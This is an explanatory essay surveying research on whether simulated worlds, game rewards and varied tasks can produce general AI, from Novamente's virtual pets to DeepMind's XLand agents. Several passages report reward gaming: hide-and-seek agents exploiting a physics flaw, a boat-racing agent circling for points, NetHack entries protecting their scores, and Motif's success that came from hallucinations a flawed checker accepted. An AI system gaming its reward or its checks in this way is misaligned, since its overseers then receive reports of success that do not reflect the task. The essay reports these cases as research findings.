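One explanation is that the worlds were too simple, but I would not expect a richer one to have helped much at that stage. The dog couldn't yet draw simple conclusions about who owned a ball, even though these worlds gave it plenty of chances to do so. Their simplicity might well have stopped the project eventually. They gave the dog coordinates and a short list of possible actions, while a real puppy has to make sense of light, smell and its own weight. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious whether worlds like Multiverse were rich enough for a young artificial mind to become a powerful AGI, and they were also using the PetBrain to control a Nao, a small humanoid robot. A 2011 paper by Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, likewise covered both animated and robotic agents.

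There is better evidence that slow program search was a problem. Small changes in the settings could lengthen a search from seconds to an hour, even for tricks built from a handful of ready-made actions. Longer programs would have been harder to find, and the parts of OpenCog meant to make the search manageable were unfinished. More owners would have supplied more demonstrations, but the software would still have had to find a program that fitted them.

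Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, liked the philosophy behind the pets but worried that people would tire of training them. In *Virtual pets that can learn*, Roy also asked what results showed that Goertzel's team was making progress compared with earlier attempts. Novamente's answer to boredom was its pooled memory, which would make the pets quicker to teach as more people used them. But this depended on having many owners, so the pets would have been slowest to learn for the first owners.

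The need for money made all of this harder. Novamente's team, which Goertzel's CV puts at 15 programmers and scientists, was trying to build a commercial game product and a general theory of mind at the same time. The product was supposed to bring in both funds and teachers, so a delay to the pets held up everything else. DeepMind later got around the shortage of teachers by recording people in its Playroom, but those players were producing training data rather than raising one agent over months or years as Goertzel had imagined.

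Goertzel's defenders can fairly reply that a project this small is weak evidence against the idea. Small language models also looked unimpressive, for example on Patel and Pavlick's direction words. OpenCog was also never complete. A 2012 copy of its wiki, *CogPrime Overview*, describes the design as only partially implemented, while arguing that a finished system with a modest amount of experience would reach human-level intelligence. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) uses cognitive synergy to explain why intermediate progress is hard to measure. If the parts work well only in combination, tests of an unfinished system will make the design look worse than it is.

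This reply protects the idea from the pets' failure, but it also makes their successes weak evidence for it. Researchers who trained language models could measure how performance changed as the models grew. Novamente could have done something similar by counting how many attempts a new dog needed to learn a trick, first when the shared memory held ten tricks and then when it held a thousand. A steep fall in the number of attempts would have been evidence that many teachers could raise a mind together. Without a large public release, the company had too few owners to run that test, and the teaching claim remains largely untested in the form Goertzel gave it.

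Goertzel kept working on the design and now heads SingularityNET, a company developing OpenCog's successor, Hyperon. In a talk from about 2024, reported in IFLScience's *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*, he credited ChatGPT and similar models with making the world aware of the possibility of AGI. He did not think language models were themselves the path to AGI, because he believed they lacked a genuine understanding of the world. But he thought they could be part of an AGI, perhaps inside Hyperon. In 2008 he had expected virtual animals to learn language gradually, through gestures and years of interaction with people. A model trained on text could now supply much of that language from the start.

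## Whether a game score is a sufficient teacher

Novamente's dogs needed people to praise and scold them, and few owners would have kept that up for years. An agent that learns from a game score can play all night with nobody watching. The reward claim is that an agent can learn from such a signal alone, as long as its world is rich enough.

### The argument for reward

Four DeepMind researchers made the full case in 2021, after most of the game-playing agents described below. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argued in four steps:

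1. A single number, which the agent receives at every step, can represent a very wide range of goals.
2. In a complex world, earning a lot of reward takes many abilities. A squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it put them and mislead rivals about the place.
3. Anything that earns as much reward as possible in such a world must therefore have those abilities.
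4. An agent that learns by trial and error can, in practice, find behaviour of this kind.

The first three steps support what they called the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and the fourth is a separate conjecture. They thought the choice of reward hardly mattered. An agent that received a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation. They preferred trial and error to learning from a large fixed body of data, which they thought would work only for problems whose solutions were already largely in the data. For example, a record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

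The third step is true almost by definition, because if success requires an ability, any agent that succeeds has it. But this doesn't tell an engineer whether a learning program will succeed or how long it will take. Silver and colleagues didn't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accepted that someone could construct worlds where learning fails. They also allowed for innate knowledge, such as a newborn gazelle's ability to run from a lion, so their hypothesis doesn't require agents to start from scratch. Most of the game-playing agents did start from scratch, so they test the fourth step in its hardest form.

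*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the first step, arguing that intelligence involves weighing conflicting objectives, which a single number may not capture. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that one number can combine several objectives with different weights, but someone then has to choose the weights. A kitchen robot that earns 1 for each clean plate and loses 10 for each broken one will break a plate whenever this lets it clean 11 more. That is a serious worry about the robot's behavior, but the robot might still be very intelligent.

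TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) makes the more damaging objection that the thesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that it rests on repeated assertion. One can describe nearly any ability after the fact as serving some reward, so the squirrel example doesn't favor the hypothesis over its rivals. The fourth step is much less vague, because researchers can build the agent, put it in a world and measure how much experience it needs.

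### Learning from pixels and points

DeepMind did this in Labyrinth, an early version of DeepMind Lab. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), the agent received an 84-by-84-pixel colour image, along with its last action and last reward. About 15 times per second of game time, it chose among 17 actions, such as moving, turning and looking up or down. Each image showed only what was in front of the agent, so its neural network also had a memory that carried over information from earlier images.

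In some of the 13 levels, the agent gathered fruit or found its way around a fixed maze. In others, it played laser tag against the game's built-in opponents. The hardest mazes were new in every episode. The agent earned 1 point for an apple and 10 for reaching the goal, and each time it reached the goal, it started again from another place. To do well, it had to explore first and then use what it remembered to get back to the goal as often as possible.

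The agent learned by an actor-critic method. The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates V(s), the discounted return that the agent can expect from its present situation s. After n more steps, the program compares this estimate with what happened:

A = r₁ + γr₂ + ... + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the situation n steps later, and the critic's estimate for s′ stands in for all the rewards still to come. If the advantage, A, is positive, the result was better than expected, and training makes the actions that led to it more probable in proportion to A. Training also moves the critic's estimate towards the observed result.

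Suppose the critic's estimate at a junction is 0.5. The agent turns left and gets nothing, then goes forward and picks up an apple worth 1. The estimate for its new position is 0.3. With γ = 0.9, A is 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.3 − 0.5, or about 0.64, so the agent becomes more likely to turn left at that junction. Without the apple, A would have been about −0.26, and it would have become less likely to do so. (DeepMind's agent looked 20 steps ahead instead of two.)

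The critic doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards, because the advantage A soon settles at zero if the agent never finds an apple. On one fruit-gathering level, the plain actor-critic agent learned nothing in all its training.

Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave their agent, UNREAL, three further tasks:

- In pixel control, it learned which actions would most change each of 400 small squares of the image. Large changes often mark important events, such as reaching an object or turning a corner.
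- In reward prediction, it looked at three recent images and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Half the examples came from the rare moments when there was a reward.
- In value replay, the critic practised again on recent experience.

UNREAL's tasks shared parts of the network that chose the actions, so the agent could learn to see and move around before it had earned much reward. Its average performance across the levels rose from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, and the median rose from 45% to 92%. The paper says the average more than doubled, but only the median did. UNREAL also matched the plain agent's best scores with about a tenth of the experience. These figures come from the best three of 50 settings, so they show what the method could do with good tuning.

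UNREAL got no information that the plain agent lacked, so Silver and colleagues could cite it in support of their view. They did argue that a good agent would use other signals from its experience to help it earn reward. But learning from the score by itself had been slow, and Hermann and colleagues' word-learning agent, trained in the same kind of rooms, had learned nothing from reward alone.

The choice of extra task mattered too. When Jaderberg and colleagues had an agent reconstruct the whole image, it learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than the plain agent. They suspected it spent too much effort on parts of the scene that were irrelevant to reward.

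### A thousand games and few rewards

DeepMind Lab's designers put the apples where an agent could find them, whereas OpenAI's Universe used software that other people had written for human users. The first release had 1,000 Flash games, the Atari games, and 80 small browser tasks that ranged from clicking a button to replying to an email. OpenAI also had permission to add commercial games such as Portal and RimWorld.

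Only 100 of the Flash games in OpenAI's Universe came with a reward function. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a separate network to read the number off the screen, even when the background moved or the font was odd. Unlike DeepMind Lab, Universe didn't pause while the agent chose an action. Over the public internet, about 150 milliseconds passed between an event and the agent's response.

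Lag was manageable. An agent learned Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, in a version so fast that human players scored only −11. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games, where points come quickly. Agents struggled on some browser tasks because they could not find the actions that led to a reward. OpenAI solved those tasks by having agents imitate recordings of people doing them.

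Web pages were so hard because an untrained agent would almost never complete a task by chance. Suppose booking a flight takes six correct actions in a row, and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in 64 million attempts, and a real page has far more than 20 places to click. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) described the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, noting that one mistake can ruin a whole sequence.

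A designer can give partial credit, but has to do so separately for each task. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), which grew out of the browser tasks, lists its two main challenges as defining rewards well and collecting enough varied tasks. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on web agents for Universe, later told the podcaster Patel that the reward was too sparse to learn from (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

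Agents in Universe could learn only where nearly random behaviour could already reach a reward. This was so even though Universe had far more variety than DeepMind Lab, which should have been an advantage if the general argument for reward is right.

### Opponents that improve

A maze has a fixed difficulty, so a beginner may never reach the goal and an expert has little left to learn. In self-play, an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, so they improve as it does.

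Self-play also makes the results more informative. A beginner that loses 99 games out of 100 to an expert gets, on average, about 0.08 bits of information from each result, compared with a full bit when it plays a copy of itself and wins about half its games. But the agent can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, by learning to beat its latest opponent and forgetting how to beat older ones. Researchers guard against this by having it play a range of old and new opponents.

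Silver and colleagues' leading example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. In Go, its reward was zero until the game ended, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings as it learned to play better than people. Four projects then used self-play in simulated worlds.

| Agents | Experience | Result | Help beyond winning and losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag (DeepMind) | About 450,000 games each, or four years of play | Won more often than strong human players on maps new to both | Internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag |
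| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years of play | Beat the world champions at Dota 2 by two games to none | Rewards for gold, kills and other gains |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Up to 200 years of play per agent in an early version | Ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players | Recordings of human games |
| Hide-and-seek (OpenAI) | Nearly 500 million games | Six successive strategies that nobody had programmed | A reward at every step for hiding or finding |

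In Capture the Flag, which ran on the Quake III engine, two teams each tried to take the other's flag and bring it home. The agents saw only pixels, as in Labyrinth, and made about 4,500 decisions in a five-minute game, so the final result gave little information about which decisions had been good. DeepMind gave each agent its own internal rewards for events during the game. It trained 30 agents together and periodically replaced the weaker agents' networks and internal rewards with those of stronger agents, changing the rewards slightly. Winning was the only fixed goal, but DeepMind needed this selection as well as the agents' learning to find rewards that led to it.

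OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played games that can last from ten minutes to an hour. OpenAI's researchers chose intermediate rewards for Dota 2 by hand, and the agents read the state of the game as a list of numbers instead of the screen. After ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the champions, OG, in April 2019, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. AlphaStar began by imitating human players, which already made it better than most of those players. It then trained in a league where some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in others. DeepMind found the human recordings critical to AlphaStar's success, so the project is poor evidence that reward alone is enough to train an agent.

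Hide-and-seek was closest to what Silver and colleagues had in mind. The hiders earned 1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. The seekers had to stand still at the start, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither side earned anything for touching the boxes and ramps in the room. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by blocking the doorways with boxes. The seekers then learned to push a ramp against a wall and climb over, and the hiders learned to take the ramps away first.

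After about 380 million games, the seekers exploited a flaw in the physics. An agent could stand on a box, grab it, and still push itself along, carrying the box with it. Seekers used a ramp to climb onto a box, rode it to the shelter, and looked over the wall. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes in place. In other versions of the game, hiders pushed ramps out through the walls of the play area, or ran away endlessly when the area had no walls, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air. An OpenAI boat-racing agent had similarly circled to collect points instead of finishing its race.

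Judged by reward alone, riding a box was as good a discovery as building a shelter. This supports the second step of the argument, since clever opponents do create a need for new abilities. But the room held only boxes, ramps and walls, and the agents had begun to run out of new ways to use them. More self-play there could have made them better at hide-and-seek or exposed more errors in the simulator, but it could not have taught them to read.

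Someone who played Dota for eight hours a day would need 135,000 years to get as much experience as OpenAI Five. Simulated experience is easy to generate, though, and Silver and colleagues had never promised efficiency. The bigger problem was that so much experience taught the agents so little they could use outside the game. Even within Dota, OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the more than 100 characters. The Capture the Flag agents coped with new maps, but only while playing Capture the Flag. OpenAI gave its hide-and-seek agents five other tasks, involving counting, memory and building, to test whether they had learned anything general. Their earlier practice helped modestly on three.

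AlphaZero used the same general learning method to master Go, chess and shogi, but DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so no single network could play all three. Self-play also needs an opponent and a rule that decides who won, which tasks like booking a flight don't have.

### The NetHack Challenge

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has no opponent to copy either. To win, or "ascend", the player must go down through about 50 levels of monsters and traps, retrieve an amulet, and get back out with it. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Death is permanent, and each new game has a different dungeon. Even good human players usually rely on long written guides.

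*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reported on a contest between agents that learned and hand-written bots. The character's role changed from game to game, so an entry could not specialise in easy roles. Entries could use 113 actions, and finalists played 4,096 test games per submission.

Hand-written bots took the top three places. The best had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap at more than four times, perhaps because it compares the bots with purely neural agents. RAPH, which won the neural category, was a hybrid. Its network had learned to fight, while hand-written rules decided when to fight, eat or explore. No entry came close to winning the game. A player can win with a score as low as 12,200, but the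 average winning human run scores nearly seven million.

The winning bot, AutoAscend, followed strategies that could interrupt one another. It explored until it saw a monster, then fought, and broke off to heal if it was badly hurt. When it was about to faint from hunger and had nothing to eat, it prayed, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. A programmer who has read the guides can write this prayer rule in a few lines. A learning agent would have to starve many times, happen to pray at the right moments, and work out from the score that praying helped and that praying again too soon did harm. Hambro and colleagues gave much the same explanation, that strategies are hard to discover when there are many actions and few rewards, and that it was unclear how to give a learning agent the knowledge in the guides.

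The contest was therefore not a fair comparison of two ways of learning, because the bots' programmers had done the learning for them. The organisers had also chosen NetHack partly because it took little computing power to run, so no entry had anything like OpenAI Five's resources. But more computing power may not have been enough. Piterbarg and colleagues used AutoAscend to generate a large set of demonstrations, then trained networks to imitate the bot, in some cases with reinforcement learning as well. These networks beat earlier neural agents by 127% when learning only from recordings, and by 25% when they could also play. The researchers still found that scaling up alone would not close the gap with the best bots.

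The score was also a poor guide to winning. Some expert players ascend while deliberately keeping their score as low as possible. Some contest entries kept weak characters on the top levels, away from the dangerous monsters. This protected their scores but made winning impossible and probably contributed to many deaths by starvation. For this reason, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports a second measure alongside the score. This measure uses records of human games to estimate the chance that a human player would ascend with a character that deep and that experienced.

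A better reward can create its own problems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent called Motif, whose reward came from a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in NetHack. Motif reached an unprecedented 40% success rate on the task of finding a character called the Oracle. But the agent had been hallucinating inside the game, and the program that checked for success detected the Oracle's image next to the agent without testing whether it was real.

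*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Astra had written its own software for reading the screen, sending commands and keeping notes, and it could consult the game's source code. Kenny had spent months trying to design such software by hand, but wrote none of the version that won. Astra could also draw on what people had written about NetHack, which the learning agents of 2021 could not, so its win is little evidence in favour of learning from a score.

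Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, noted that Astra and earlier winning bots had needed lucky dungeons and easy roles. (Astra played a Valkyrie, one of the stronger characters in the 2021 contest.) Their company, Antithesis, makes software that searches for bugs by exploring what a program can do. With help from AI agents, it can now find a winning sequence of moves within five minutes for nearly 80% of NetHack's starting points. However, searching a game's possible futures for a winning route is easier than winning with only one life.

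Learning from scratch has also improved, though in a simpler game. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a small network on Craftax, which borrows from NetHack and rewards an agent the first time it reaches each of 67 achievements. After 20 billion steps, with no human examples, the agent earned 71% of the maximum reward. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to the sixth dungeon level.

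Cornelisse also found that an untrained agent reached only 14 of the 67 achievements in 1,000 episodes. These included making a wooden pickaxe and, very rarely, entering the dungeon. An agent could reach the other 53 only by learning from the easier ones. Craftax's designers had in effect arranged the rewards as a series of steps towards the end of the game. NetHack also gives points along the way, but an agent can keep collecting them without getting any closer to the amulet.

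## Whether varied tasks produce general ability

The breadth claim is that agents such as OpenAI Five and AlphaZero were narrow because their training was narrow, and that an agent trained on enough different tasks would also cope with new ones.

How strongly success on a new task suggests general ability depends on how much the task differs from those the agent trained on. The new task may be in the same simulator, with the same objects, physics and controls. It may be in a different simulator, where the agent sees unfamiliar things and its actions have different effects. Or it may be in the real world, such as in a kitchen or someone's inbox. A general intelligence would have to handle all three, but nearly all the evidence from agents trained from scratch comes from new tasks in the same simulator.

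### New levels of a familiar game

At first, agents struggled even with new levels of a game they had trained on. Researchers usually tested agents on their training levels, which makes it impossible to tell skill from memory. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed badly on the eleventh.

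To measure the problem, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game. A program generates each level from a number, so there are always new levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. (In a later experiment, agents had learned to reach the right-hand end, not the coin.) The researchers gave each agent a fixed set of levels and 256 million steps of practice, then tested it on levels it had not seen. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents completed, for a small neural network and a larger one.

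| Training levels | Small network, familiar levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, familiar levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks were nearly perfect on those levels and failed a third of the others. They had overfitted, learning the details of particular levels instead of how to play. The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels to eliminate most of the overfitting. In a maze game where the agent could see only the squares around it, training on 1,000 mazes gave a success rate of 68% on new ones, and reaching 98% took 64,000.

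Training on more levels helped. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones during training also helped, because the agent could no longer repeat a memorised route.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and had to finish each one to reach the next. They became good at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

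Procgen became a shared benchmark and the basis for a 2020 contest. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the organisers believed it was the first contest to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks. But the original Procgen experiments trained a new agent for each of the 16 games, so they don't show whether practice at one game helps with another. They do support the claim that varied training helps an agent handle new levels of the same game, though agents needed thousands of examples per game.

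### What makes up a task in XLand

DeepMind's XLand varied the game as well as the level. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines each task as a combination of a world, a goal for each player, and the other players' behaviour.

The world is a walled arena with floors at several heights, some joined by ramps. A program lays out the floor, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or player, which reappears at its starting point three seconds later. The agent sees the arena in the first person, as in DeepMind Lab.

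A goal is a combination of simple conditions, each of which is true or false at any moment. Take these four:

- c₁: I am holding a purple sphere.
- c₂: I am near a yellow sphere.
- c₃: I can see my opponent.
- c₄: My opponent is not holding the yellow sphere.

One possible goal is (c₁ and c₂) or (c₂ and c₃ and c₄). If a true condition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is

r = max[min(c₁, c₂), min(c₂, c₃, c₄)]

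A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a point for every step in which its goal holds. The goal holds when at least one of its options succeeds, and an option succeeds when all its conditions hold. For example, an empty-handed agent standing near the yellow sphere and looking at an empty-handed opponent fails the first option but meets the second, so it earns a point for that step.

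Hide-and-seek in XLand needs only one condition for each player. The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay unseen. Stooke and colleagues calculated that about 200 basic conditions give more than 10³⁷ two-player games with goals of this form. That figure overstates XLand's variety, because changing a purple sphere to a yellow one counts as a new game even though the problem is almost the same.

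Other players, whose goals the agent is never told, add a different kind of variety. Suppose the agent has to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the other player runs off with the purple one, the agent should fetch the yellow one. If the other player removes the agent from the arena on sight, the agent should first stay out of view.

### How the agents trained

Most tasks picked at random from such a huge collection are useless for training, because the agent either cannot score or scores without trying. Stooke and colleagues had each agent audition its tasks. The agent played a candidate task ten times, and so did a control program that acted at random. The agent then trained on the task only if three things were true:

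- The agent rarely scored highly, so it still had something to learn.
- The agent usually beat the random program by some margin, so it had made a start.
- The random program scored badly, so the task required some skill.

In one example from the paper, the filter rejects a task if the agent scores more than 450 of the 900 points in any of its ten attempts. As the agents improved, harder tasks began to pass the filter. Later agents trained in more competitive games, with stronger opponents and fewer ways to score, though nobody had designed the program to favour such games.

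The filter cannot help an agent that never scores, so Stooke and colleagues changed the reward for the first two rounds of training. The agent earned a point for meeting its goal, then another for undoing it, then another for meeting it again. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that is already scoring may lose points by touching anything. The altered reward encouraged it to move things around and find out what happened.

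The network also had a part for handling goals with several options. It predicted how much reward the agent would get from the whole goal and from each option separately, and switched its attention to an option that looked better than the current plan. In one test, the agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Putting the pyramid near a yellow sphere would also earn reward. The predicted value of that option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere.

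Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds for choosing tasks. Slightly altered copies of the better agents replaced the weaker ones, so the thresholds evolved much as the internal rewards of DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents had.

Stooke and colleagues trained agents in five rounds, which they called generations. The best agent from each generation became the teacher for the next, in which new networks learned partly by matching the teacher's choice of actions and could then improve on them. Past winners also joined the pool of opponents. Each agent in the last generation took 200 billion steps, or about 850 years of play at the game's normal speed. According to DeepMind, this training covered roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, combined into 3.4 million tasks.

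Varied tasks did little without these training methods. When the researchers removed the filter and the altered reward from early training, the agents learned nothing useful. In a later generation, removing only the filter cut the agents' score on their weakest games by about 65%. The researchers therefore had to work out how an agent in XLand should find the few tasks it was ready for. The breadth claim leaves this out and suggests that a large enough supply of tasks would be sufficient.

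### Measuring breadth

An average score can hide failure. An agent that plays 40% of games perfectly and scores nothing in the rest has the same average as one that scores 40% in every game, but the second agent is broader.

Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's score in each game by the best result that a group of reference agents could achieve. They then sorted the games from the agent's worst to its best and recorded the score at each percentile from 0 to 50. A 10th-percentile score of 80%, for example, means that the agent reached at least 80% of the reference result in nine games out of ten. One agent counted as better than another only if it did at least as well at every percentile and better at one or more. The narrow expert in the example scores zero at every percentile up to the 50th, so it ranks below the generalist.

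On the held-out test tasks, the best agent's 10th-percentile score rose from 23% after the second generation to 82% after the fifth, and its median score rose from 79% to 112%. The agent scored in 95% of the tasks, and Stooke and colleagues concluded that the rest were impossible even for people. Most of the impossible tasks required the agent to make another player pick something up or stand on a particular floor.

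A median of 112% means only that the agent beat the reference agents, which may have been far from perfect. An agent also counted as having scored in a task if it met the goal for a single step out of 900. The 10th-percentile figure is better evidence of breadth, because it would be low for an agent that did well in only some games.

### New games, and where the agents got stuck

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points out of 900 on these tasks. In capture the flag, the best fourth-generation agent could reach the opponent's base but often lost its way home with the cube, while its successor usually got back. In hide-and-seek, the newer agent hid behind a ramp so that the seeker had to walk round it. As the seeker, it followed its opponent closely after finding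 it instead of standing still.

Stooke and colleagues tested whether their final agent had become better at hide-and-seek while training on other games. They took 13 snapshots of the agent during training and played them against one another in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking. This is good evidence that practice at some games improved play in another, but the games were closely related. The agent had often trained on goals that involved seeing another player, though never against a player whose goal was to stay unseen.

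Some behaviour looked more inventive. In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab, and walked up it. In another, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both the black and the yellow, while keeping those two from being near each other. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute and stopped when the arrangement was right. The agent received no information about its reward while playing, so it had to recognise success from what it saw. DeepMind said that such behaviour often appeared to be accidental, even though it occurred consistently.

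Further training on a particular task brought large gains. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the agent got 39% of the maximum 900 points without practice and 77% after another 100 million steps. A network trained from scratch with the same practice got 9% and never scored on most of the tasks. DeepMind described this as 30 minutes of training, which is how long its computers took to run about five months of continuous play.

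The agent's failures reflected the limits of its training worlds. When a chasm lay between the agent and its target, the agent walked into it and could not get out. No training world had contained a place it couldn't leave. It also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors. In another task, the other player would follow the agent anywhere, so the agent only had to lead it to the right floor. The agent never tried this at first, but learned to after the extra 100 million steps.

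### Learning a task's rules on the spot

XLand's first agents had two minutes to play a game whose rules they knew. DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to find out some of the rules for itself. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules that turn objects into other objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. The agent might see the whole rule, part of it, or only that a rule existed.

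In one task, AdA had to hold a black cube when there was none in the arena. One hidden rule would create the cube, and another would destroy the objects needed to make it. AdA got several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each, and the arena was reset between them. In the first trial or two, it tried out combinations of objects and sometimes destroyed the ones it needed. Once it found the right pair, it went straight to them in later trials. After eight trials, it did nearly as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

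AdA's network did not change during these trials, but the contents of its memory did, and the program kept them until the last trial ended. The agent had trained on a vast number of tasks, each with one to six trials, and had earned more reward when it used what it had learned earlier. Reinforcement learning had therefore produced a network that could itself learn, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. GPT-3 similarly used a few labelled examples to work out which way was "north" in a rotated grid.

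The design of the memory made a great difference. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary, could not adapt in these tasks. Adding attention, which lets a network look back at particular earlier moments, recovered most of the performance of the best design, a Transformer, which is the type of network that also underlies modern language models. An agent trained with at most six trials stopped improving after about 13. With up to 24 trials in training and a longer memory, AdA could keep improving for more than half an hour.

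Bauer and colleagues again chose tasks by difficulty. Their best method kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent got and the reward it could have got. New tasks replaced archived ones that had lower estimated regret. Agents trained on this archive did much better than agents trained on randomly chosen tasks.

More variety also helped, which is the most direct support in either project for the claim that varied tasks produce general ability. Bauer and colleagues trained networks of two sizes on a pool of 200 million tasks and on one of 25 billion. At both sizes, networks trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, especially the hardest ones. The larger network gained more. In a separate comparison, increasing network size helped agents less when their training tasks were too simple.

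Larger networks generally did better, with Transformers ranging from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Performance improved with size roughly as steadily as researchers had found in language models, and the improvement was greater when the agent had more trials. But a network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when trained from scratch. It outperformed the smaller network only when it spent its first 4 billion steps learning from a smaller teacher.

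### The comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-made tasks, after 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and XLand's rules. The players and AdA both improved over successive trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' did. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than the scores.

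AdA solved some tasks that the human players could not, probably because these tasks needed very precise control. It failed at others that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in XLand's training tasks. Showing AdA a first-person demonstration before it played usually helped, but on some tasks even a human demonstration could not make up for gaps in its training.

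The people had needed 23 practice tasks, while AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play. The comparison is not quite fair, because the people had also spent their lives learning about objects, obstacles and tools. But they could transfer that knowledge to XLand almost at once from a completely different setting, whereas AdA needed to have trained on something similar within XLand.

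### Leaving the simulator

In 2021, DeepMind claimed only that its agents were starting to be "generally capable within this task space". In both papers, it tested the agents only in XLand, including in the experiments with further training. The hand-made tasks had new goals and layouts, but the same shapes, colours, physics and controls.

Neither agent could have moved to another simulator unchanged. Each received its goal as a code built from XLand's objects and conditions, such as "near" or "hold", so giving it a goal like opening a door or replying to an email would have meant replacing the part of the network that read the code. Researchers could have kept the rest and trained it further in, say, a Procgen game. If a network that had practised 700,000 XLand games then learned faster than one that had practised a thousand, the extra variety would have been useful in another simulator.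 Without such a result, XLand's success doesn't show whether the extra variety taught the agent anything beyond XLand.

The agents' failures give some reason to doubt that varied tasks produce general ability. An agent that had never seen an inescapable hole behaved as if there were none, and one that had rarely needed tools didn't use them. Variety taught the agents to cope with the kinds of differences the designers had thought to include. Designers can add holes, tools and doors, but the real world contains many things that nobody would think to add.

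It isn't clear how many tasks it would take to produce general ability. Agents needed thousands of levels to generalise in CoinRun and tens of thousands in the mazes, while AdA was still improving as its tasks increased from millions to billions. After XLand appeared, *Proposal*, by Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, suggested measuring how an agent's ability to generalise depends on the complexity of the problem. They thought this varying complexity was a key difference between reinforcement learning and language modelling. If the number of tasks needed rises steeply with complexity, more computing power alone might never be enough.

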